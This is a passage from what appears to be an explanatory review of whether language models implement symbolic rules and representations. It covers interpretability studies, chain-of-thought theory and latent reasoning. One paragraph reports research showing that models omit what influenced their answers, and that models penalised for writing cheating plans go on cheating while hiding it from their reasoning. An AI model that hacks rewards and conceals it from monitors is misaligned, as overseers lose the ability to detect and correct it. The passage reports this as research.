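McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They guessed that a model's vector for a full stop might summarise the sentence before it, and trained a new network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. The network succeeded every time for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and did equally well with DISCOVER's vectors when the roles were subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammatical structure. The full-stop vectors therefore seem to store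 mainly word order, which is less than a linguist's tree diagram would contain. The test also could not show that the language models use this structure themselves, because a new network reconstructed the sentences.

A further experiment addressed this by testing GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, on six tasks: arithmetic with small whole numbers, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the whole input in every layer, except those for wording that never changed, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer. Its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks, with the largest gap, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x".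 Each token's vector also had to include information about the tokens before it.

### Editing part of a representation

If the subject of a sentence has its own component in the vector, changing that component should change the output in the way a rule about subjects predicts. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", then subtracted the component for "polite" as an adjective on the object and added one for "polite" on the subject. After edits of this kind, the model behaved as if it had read the edited sentence, in this case "The polite economists stopped the tourists", 98 percent of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 95.8 percent of the time, even though a verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural. Replacing the component for 3 with one for 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like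 this worked 97.8 percent of the time. The average accuracy across 31 types of edit was 90.3 percent.

These edits are better evidence than replacing everything at once, because they show that the components work separately. They also show that GPT-OSS differs from an ordinary computer program, which usually stores a variable's value in one place. Editing a word's vector was almost enough to change the word's identity in GPT-OSS, but changing its position in the structure also required editing the vectors of many other words.

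The full-stop experiment is better evidence than the failed edits that a model's symbols are only approximate. The new network was trained only on real vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer. Yet on sentences with varied grammar, it reconstructed 71 percent from the real vectors and 96 percent from DISCOVER's versions of them. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy form of a symbolic structure and that DISCOVER cleans it up. This conclusion fits limitivism. Some of the noise may be other information that GPT-OSS needs and the new network does not.

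McCoy and colleagues also had to rule out that the formula had stored a separate code for each pairing, as in the solution with a million vectors. They withheld some pairings from DISCOVER's training, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network's codes for different pairings were unrelated, DISCOVER could not work out the missing ones. At best, it could place the familiar elements and guess the order of the other n, which would succeed one time in n!, or one in six for three elements. With larger numbers of unfamiliar pairings, DISCOVER did much better than such guessing on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

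McCoy and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the method. They chose the roles in advance, so a good fit shows that those roles are sufficient to describe the vectors, but the network may use a simpler set. They studied only tasks that a short symbolic program could perform perfectly, which leaves out most uses of a language model. They do not explain how a network builds these vectors or claim that it multiplies fillers by roles.

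### Attention heads that handle variables

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model uses variables. The task resembles Marcus's experiment with infants. Meta's Llama3-70B receives two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and has to complete a third. The tokens are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together does not help. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

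The explanation concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. A head compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from each position it can look at. Where the two match well, it copies over a third vector, the "value". Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that work in sequence. Suppose the prompt is "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, glove paper", and the right continuation is "glove":

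1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work out which variable a token stands for. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key of the first "lamp". The value that the head copies describes where the first "lamp" was in its example, and not which word it was. The result amounts to "same as the first item", or A, and is much the same at the second "stone".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they look back at the last item of each complete example, find A both times and predict A again.
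3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, turn the variable back into a word. They find the token that stands for A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "glove".

Programmers know the last step as dereferencing, which means using a variable to look up its value.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token ends an example but stands for different variables, as in "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". They copied a head's activity at the final "lamp" from one prompt to the other. This pushed the model towards the answer required by the pattern in the source prompt, which would not happen if the head represented only the word. They also disabled heads, and concluded that the three-stage mechanism is necessary and sufficient for the task.

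This is good evidence that a network can learn an operation over variables. But the task has only two rules and three positions, and a mechanism that handles "same as the first item" may not extend to longer or nested structures. Marcus could also accept the result as a case of a network implementing symbols, though he, Fodor and Pylyshyn did not expect ordinary training to produce them so readily.

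### Training data and network design

The transformer's design might explain why these mechanisms develop. Attention compares tokens with each other, which helps detect when two of them are the same, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested this by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt, and varying the training data and the design separately.

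Their main measure is the flip rate. They first averaged the network's activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Call these averages e_ABA and e_ABB. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity z at that position to

z − e_ABA + e_ABB

and left the tokens alone. For a new ABB prompt, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. If it is high, the network must represent the rule separately from the particular tokens, and its answer must depend on that representation.

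The flip rate was near 0 percent with 200 training examples and reached 100 percent at 100,000. The low rate with 200 examples is not surprising, because they can include at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Networks trained on so few examples could not do the task on new prompts at all.

Networks that do the task well without representing the rule are more informative. Li and Webb produced such networks by training them with some tokens that appeared only as A and others that appeared only as B. A network can then recognise the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it to anything. All the networks scored near the maximum on prompts like those in training, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent when no token had a fixed role to almost 0 when every token did. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5 percent for networks trained on two rules and 95 percent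 for networks trained on ten. Networks with small vocabularies eventually developed the mechanism if training continued long after they had solved the task.

Changing the design made much less difference. Li and Webb built one transformer that did not share certain weights across positions and another that used the same vectors as queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100 percent. A third, which replaced the usual comparison between queries and keys, reached about 90 percent. They also trained a plain multilayer network with no attention, which receives the vectors for all the tokens joined into one long input. It reached 100 percent in all five runs but needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it also answered correctly when tokens swapped the roles they had always had in training.

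That last result matters for the older debate because it came from a plain multilayer network, the kind Marcus criticised in 2001. His network failed to copy odd numbers because the last digit had always been 0 in its training examples. Li and Webb's network could use a token in a role that the token had never filled in training, after training on thousands of other tokens in that role. It would presumably still fail on a token that never appeared in training.

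A second task gave similar results. The network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". The transformer and the plain network both had a flip rate of 100 percent. Giving tokens fixed roles lowered the rate to 44 percent.

Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not the transformer's design, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The evidence for this is strong for small networks on these tasks. But a high flip rate on two rules requires only one binary variable that does not depend on the tokens, far less structure than McCoy and colleagues describe. Li and Webb's transformers also developed only symbol abstraction heads, the first of Yang and colleagues' three kinds, and applied the rule to the new tokens by a different method. How the plain network applies the rule is unknown.

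### Arithmetic by heuristics

Much of the evidence suggests that networks have not learned an exact rule for arithmetic, even though that is where one would most expect them to. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affect the answer, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem. Only about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were needed.

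Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when one of the numbers in the problem falls within a certain range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest score. No neuron subtracts or borrows. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of the most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind, and call the whole method a "bag of heuristics".

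*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, deciding which of two quantities is larger. A combination of heuristics accounts for the models' behaviour better than the alternatives do. The paper adds that this does not rule out exact computation, and that the same model may use both.

Nikankin and colleagues looked only at answers that fit into a single token, which the model produces in one pass through its layers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. The errors were largely systematic. Lining the numbers up wrongly, or making a carrying mistake when a column added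 up to 9 or 10, accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

These mistakes look like those of someone doing long addition carelessly, so the models may follow something close to the schoolbook method. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

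(1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 2 percent and 20 borderline carries, the chance of getting every carry right is about 67 percent. The carrying errors that Bie and colleagues observed largely fit this formula. The alignment errors come from the way the text is divided into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Tokenization would not affect a rule that refers only to digits and columns.

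The findings about arithmetic heuristics and tensor product representations are compatible, because DISCOVER describes how a model stores the problem and Nikankin and colleagues describe how a model works out the answer. A model could keep exact track of which number comes first and which operation applies, then combine heuristics that each only partly determine the result. Arithmetic was the task on which DISCOVER fitted GPT-OSS least well and the only one on which it could not reliably predict new pairings. The heuristics are, however, evidence against the stronger claim that language models have learned to implement symbol systems throughout. A symbol system needs rules as well as structured representations, and evidence for rules inside these models is so far limited to much simpler tasks, such as completing ABA patterns.

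### New combinations

McCoy and colleagues withheld the unfamiliar pairings only from DISCOVER, and the networks under study had been free to learn them. DISCOVER's success with these pairings therefore does not show that the networks can handle new combinations, and networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often could not.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word, to show how a network could have orderly representations and still fail in this way. In a well-known result, word2vec's vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes close to its vector for "queen". The vectors therefore appear to have parts that correspond to royalty and sex. But word2vec is only a table of vectors, and it learns each one from the texts in which the word occurs. If "queen" never occurred in training, its entry would be meaningless,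 and the system would not use the other three words to fill it in.

McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the explanation applies to language models, which are more complex than a table. Li and Webb's results suggest that the answer depends on the training. When tokens swapped roles, their networks succeeded with large vocabularies but failed with small ones. A language model may therefore combine common words and structures as freely as a symbolic program does, but be much less dependable with notation that is rare in its training data.

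### What single neurons represent

Connectionists traditionally looked for meaning in patterns across many units, and thought that a single unit need not have any. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces this view to a 1986 paper by Smolensky. Later studies seemed to support a stronger version. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. In the standard example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

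Nick Cammarata, who helped to establish that view, now rejects it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 percent more have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures seem to come from a neuron's job broadening during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

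*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a related model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the studied neuron activity to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The paper also found some neurons that respond to unrelated things.

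A whole model can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons can be described. inneratom-ai (2026) ran the same kind of test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the word "John" more likely, which explains why it is active both in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also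 found that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

The claim that single units have no meaning of their own therefore looks wrong for neurons in current language models. Smolensky's more cautious version, that concepts need not correspond to single units, still fits the evidence. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network already had a neuron for nationality and another for generation.

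Readable neurons are also compatible with tensor product representations, because the two findings concern different parts of a transformer. DISCOVER analyses the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer. The neurons are inside the layers, where they take this vector as input and add to it. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that there is much more need to compress information in the residual stream than in the neurons, so overlapping codes should occur mainly in the residual stream.

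A symbol system needs more than neurons with clear meanings. If one neuron stood for cats and another for dogs, both would be active for "cats chase dogs" and for "dogs chase cats". The network would also need a way to represent which animal is the subject, such as neurons that respond to a word only in a particular role, or vectors that combine a word with its role.

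## Whether written reasoning is symbol manipulation

To represent the fact that cats chase dogs, a network has to record in its vectors which animal does the chasing. When it writes "cats chase dogs", the word order shows this. Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, so their reasoning passes through discrete symbols whatever the vectors contain. It is less clear whether the form of those symbols determines the next step, as it does in a symbolic program.

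### One step of a chain of thought

Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 6 and has written "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 =". The text passes through the network's layers, which produce a vector of several thousand numbers at the last position. The network turns this vector into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice of token is, as in the verb network of 1986. If the scores for "42", "48" and "36" are 9, 5 and 4, the other tokens score far lower, and T is 1, the probabilities are about 97.6, 1.8 and 0.7 percent. Ordinary code then picks one token and adds it to the text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as collapsing the vector into one discrete word. Later steps can still use the vectors for earlier words, but anyone with the text and the weights could recompute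 those vectors. The text is therefore a complete record of what one step passes to the next.

This resembles a Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. Like a reasoning model, it stores intermediate results outside itself, reads them back, and can take as many steps as a problem needs. Unlike a Turing machine, a model can look at all its earlier text at once and can never erase any of it, but these differences are minor.

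The larger difference is in how each chooses the next symbol. A Turing machine follows a short table of rules, such as "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0, move left and go to state 5". A model uses billions of weights to compute a probability for each possible next symbol, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The weights fix the probabilities for any given text, but nothing ensures that they treat every case of the same form alike. GPT-5, for instance, added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three.

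### How writing adds computing power

Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from the first layer to the last. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. A model with 80 layers that answers at once can therefore do at most 80 layers of work in sequence, however long the question. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do up to 80,000. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an increase in the network's "effective depth".

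Theorists measure the effect by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, though the number of gates may grow with the input. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Even multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer without first writing out reasoning inside TC⁰, assuming a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

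Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and some further problems |
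| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row follows from two bounds. A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t written steps, and a Turing machine can simulate t written steps of a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. If t is polynomial in n, both bounds are too.

To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine would now be reading. It adds up the moves so far to find the current square, and then it can use attention to find the token from the machine's last visit to that square and read the symbol written there. For example, if the machine started on square 0 and moved right, right and left,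 it is now on square 1. It was last there during its second step, so the second token contains the symbol.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a different construction, in which each token records the output of one gate in a circuit. The number of tokens therefore equals the number of gates, however deep the circuit is. Feng and colleagues apply similar ideas to school mathematics. They prove that a transformer with five layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime number, whatever their length, if it writes out one simplification at a time. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answered directly would have to grow in size faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression.

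These proofs have two limitations. First, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling vectors, though Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited. Second, the impossibility results for direct answers depend on a conjecture that certain problems in P lie outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that many do, but nobody has proved it for a single problem.

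### A ball under five cups

Tracking a ball under five cups shows how writing out steps gives a model extra power. The ball starts under cup 2, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 1, then 4 and 1. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces "5, 5, 1, 4". Each step needs only the last position and the next swap. There are five positions and ten possible swaps, so a network that can handle those 50 combinations can follow any number of swaps, provided it writes the position after each one.

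A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. For some problems this is easy. To find out whether a light that was off is now on, it is enough to count the flips of its switch and check whether the total is odd. With cups, the order matters. Swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes a ball from cup 1 to cup 3, while the same swaps in reverse order take it to cup 2.

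The model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For n swaps, this takes about log₂ n rounds, or 10 for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports that transformers trained on such tasks consistently learn one of two mechanisms, both of which involve combining swaps in this way. A model with a fixed number of layers can complete only a limited number of rounds, so the method fails when there are too many swaps.

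The number five matters because rearrangements of up to four objects can be tracked with a shortcut of fixed depth. For five objects, no such shortcut exists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, which few theorists expect. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that following chess moves, running program code and keeping track of the characters in a long story can all contain the five-object problem.

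Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The transformers solved the task when they wrote out intermediate steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, the same as guessing among five answers. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to output the intermediate results without feeding them back in. These transformers got the same information during training but still did badly, so the benefit came from reading the results back, not from the extra training information.

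### What training finds

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them by hand. Training starts from random weights and makes small corrections on a limited set of examples. It may find weights that work on those examples but fail on longer ones.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) proves a limit of this sort. In one mathematical model of learning, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only for problems within TC⁰. This holds even if it writes out its steps, although doing so greatly expands what it could express. But *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training succeeds on some tracking tasks if the model writes its steps. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, transformers trained on worked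 solutions also did well on longer problems.

Current models vary a lot on the cups task. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested ten of them by describing five people in five rooms, listing up to 1,000 swaps, and asking where everyone ended up. The models could write out their reasoning but not run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five of the 1,000-swap documents right. Five other models got at most one right, and three of those five placed fewer people correctly than if they had answered that nobody had moved.

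The successful models wrote a lot. Sonnet 5.5 typically used about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap. The theory predicts this steady growth with n. But a model that can write enough steps can still make a mistake in any of them. When Lee had seven of the models only list the swaps and used a small program to apply them, the result was correct for every document. Because the documents had a fixed format, a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) did equally well in place of the language model. Lee was testing his own method, and he used only five documents at each length, so small differences between models mean little.

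### Rewards from exact checkers

The training of reasoning models also involves symbolic programs, which check the answers. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The best-documented early example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used two kinds of reward:

- An accuracy reward. For a mathematics problem with a definite answer, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the correct one. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared tests.
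- A format reward, for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers that separated it from the answer.

DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the answers, because it found that a model may learn to exploit errors in the network's scores. Neither rule scores the reasoning itself.

For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. As in the earlier example of learning when to use code, training compares each attempt's reward with the average. DeepSeek's method also divides the difference by the standard deviation, and the result takes the place of R − b:

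A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

If two of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful attempts get A = +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to go back and check its work, although no rule directly rewarded either change.

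The checker is used in training, but the finished model works without it, so the model has learned from exact rules without necessarily containing any. Other developers base rewards on logic puzzles with known solutions or on the proof checker Lean. Marcus can count all of this as a symbolic contribution. But a checker that tests only final answers gives the same reward to a sound argument as to one in which two mistakes cancel out, so it encourages valid steps only indirectly.

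Useful reasoning can also be hard to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed languages in a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### Whether the text describes the computation

*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to the natural habit of reading a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. Among other things, it argues that people are wrong to assume that correct-looking steps go with correct answers, or that a longer chain means a harder problem. Three kinds of experiment are relevant to this objection.

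One kind of experiment replaces the reasoning with filler. In 2022, the Google researchers who popularised chain-of-thought prompting had a model write a row of dots instead of its reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues' theory explains why, since a dot carries no result back to the first layer. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, showed that a small transformer can learn to use dots if its training is designed for this. The transformer was much better at finding three items in a list that add up to zero when it used dots. Dots give a network more positions to compute in parallel, so it can test many combinations at the same time. They do not let it do more steps in sequence, so they should not help with the cups. The result proves that a model can do useful work that does not appear in its text, though the researchers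 found this hard to teach.

A second kind of experiment trains models on faulty reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and others, 2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a trace of the steps a standard search program took to find each path. Because the steps follow exact rules, another program could check whether a trace was valid. The models did much better than ones trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

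The researchers then gave other models traces unrelated to the maze being solved. These models found paths about as well as the models with correct traces, and did better on kinds of maze that were not in the training data. So on this task, the traces did not help by recording the search. They may have given the network more positions to compute with, as dots can, or made training easier in some other way. An improvement from writing steps is therefore not evidence that the steps are valid. The models were small and learned only this task, so the result does not show that a large model's chain of thought is equally dispensable.

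The third kind tests whether models mention what influenced them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. They justified the wrong answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI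 (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). After a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

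These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out causes of the answer, but weaker evidence that the words it does contain have no effect. Someone adding a column of figures may not write down why they chose those figures, but they still use the running total they write down.

### Cases where the steps are needed

The cups example is the clearest reply to these experiments. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network's layers can carry out, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text to use them in later steps. In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought that carries out the computation from one that merely rationalises an answer. The hint experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions that a model could often answer without writing anything, so the written reasoning could be a rationalisation.

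A model can also need written steps for problems that its network has enough layers to solve without them. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, to combine two rearrangements of five items. It got 3 out of 100 cases right when it answered directly and 96 when it wrote intermediate steps. Without steps, it usually ignored the first rearrangement and gave the second as the final arrangement. The theory about depth does not explain this, because a network with dozens of layers could combine two rearrangements. The model had presumably learned to apply one rearrangement at a time, but not two in a single pass.

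*Statler* (2023) tested GPT-3 on a game with three cups. GPT-3 did much better when it stated the current position after every swap than when it was asked only for the final position, and the advantage grew with the number of swaps. A network of fixed depth can track three cups through any number of swaps without writing out the steps, so GPT-3's weaker results without them also reflected a limit on what it had learned.

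Even where steps are necessary, they need not mean what they appear to mean. A model could write "apple" for cup 1 and "river" for cup 2 and track the ball just as well, as long as it had five distinguishable tokens and used them consistently. Models write "1" and "2" because they learned from people who did, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer does little to preserve that convention.

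A more direct test is to change the text and see what follows. If someone changes "the ball is under cup 4" to "cup 2" halfway through, a system that works by manipulating the written symbols should continue from cup 2. Anthropic researchers ran tests like this in 2023, inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning or cutting it short. These changes usually altered the model's answer on some tasks but mostly left it the same on others. So how much a model depends on its written reasoning can vary greatly from task to task.

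Fodor and Pylyshyn required that the structure of the symbols cause what the machine does next. A chain of thought meets that requirement on tasks like the cups. But a learned network still determines each step and, unlike a Turing machine, can ignore or misread what it has written. This fits Smolensky's idea of a network that follows written rules one at a time.

### Reasoning in vectors

If writing helps mainly because it feeds results back to the first layer, a model could feed back the vector itself and leave out the word. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The method that drew most attention to it was Coconut, which researchers at Meta and their colleagues published in December 2024. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the general scheme. Let h_t be the vector at the end of step t, and e_(t+1) the vector that enters the first layer at the next step. Then

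written: e_(t+1) = E(the token chosen from h_t)

latent: e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here E looks up the learned vector for a token, and g either leaves h_t as it is or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of latent steps, the model returns to writing words and gives its answer. Coconut's developers first trained the model on written reasoning, then replaced more and more of the written steps with vectors. A later method, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors.

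With GPT-2 as the underlying model, Coconut solved 34.1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9 percent for written reasoning. It did better on a logic test that involved finding a route through a network of invented categories, scoring 97.0 percent compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning. One explanation for the second result is that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step can name only one category.

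In theory, latent reasoning can match a written chain of thought on any computation that involves no random choices. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarises results on looped transformers, which send the vectors at every position back through the same layers. A looped transformer can do any such computation with as many loops as the chain has steps. When the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, looped transformers can do more than written chains. In the cup example, a looped transformer can combine swaps in pairs all along the list at once, so 10 loops are enough for 1,000 swaps. The first loop produces 500 partial results, which is more than a handful of written tokens can hold. The extra computing power therefore comes from repeating the computation, and writing discrete symbols is only one way to do that.

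Latent methods have improved since Coconut, but they remain small in scale. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their method outperformed written reasoning in their experiments. It was also 9.5 percent more accurate on average than strong latent methods, with reasoning 27.2 percent shorter. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about 10 latent tokens, whereas Sonnet 5.5 wrote more than 27,000 tokens to follow 1,000 swaps. It is also uncertain what the vectors contribute. *The Weight of Silence* examines a model that reasons about chess and argues that the trained weights deserve more credit than the vectors that supposedly serve as its scratchpad. Valmeekam's mazes raise the same doubt about written traces.

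If latent reasoning matched long written reasoning on hard problems, that would be good evidence that a capable system does not need discrete symbols between its steps, and it would support Hinton's view of thought as vectors. It would not rule out symbols inside the vectors, since McCoy and colleagues found that vectors can have sentence-like structure.

Failure of latent reasoning would be harder to interpret. It might show that discrete symbols are valuable because they remove small errors. When a model writes "4", the next step receives exactly the same vector for "4" whether the model was 99 or 60 percent sure of it. In latent reasoning, a small error in a vector carries into the next step, and such errors can build up over hundreds of steps. Digital computers use discrete values for the same reason. But latent reasoning may also fail because it is hard to train. Ordinary text supplies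 trillions of examples of which word comes next, but no dataset lists the right vector for an intermediate step. Reinforcement learning also needs varied attempts to compare. Sampling words randomly provides that variety automatically, whereas most latent methods follow a single fixed path, and Zou and colleagues had to add randomness to theirs.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could train a latent model that rounds its vector after every step to the nearest of a fixed set of vectors that do not correspond to words. If rounding made long chains more reliable, some of the benefit that people now credit to language would come from discreteness. If it made no difference, the advantage of written reasoning would more likely come from the human text that models learn from.

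## How reliably reasoning models follow rules

A symbolic program that can solve a puzzle with three pieces can usually solve it with ten, because it applies the same rules more times. A reasoning model can write out as many steps as the program takes, but a network chooses each step and may choose wrongly. The usual test of how often this happens is a puzzle with a known solution procedure, such as Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For n disks, the procedure is:

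1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
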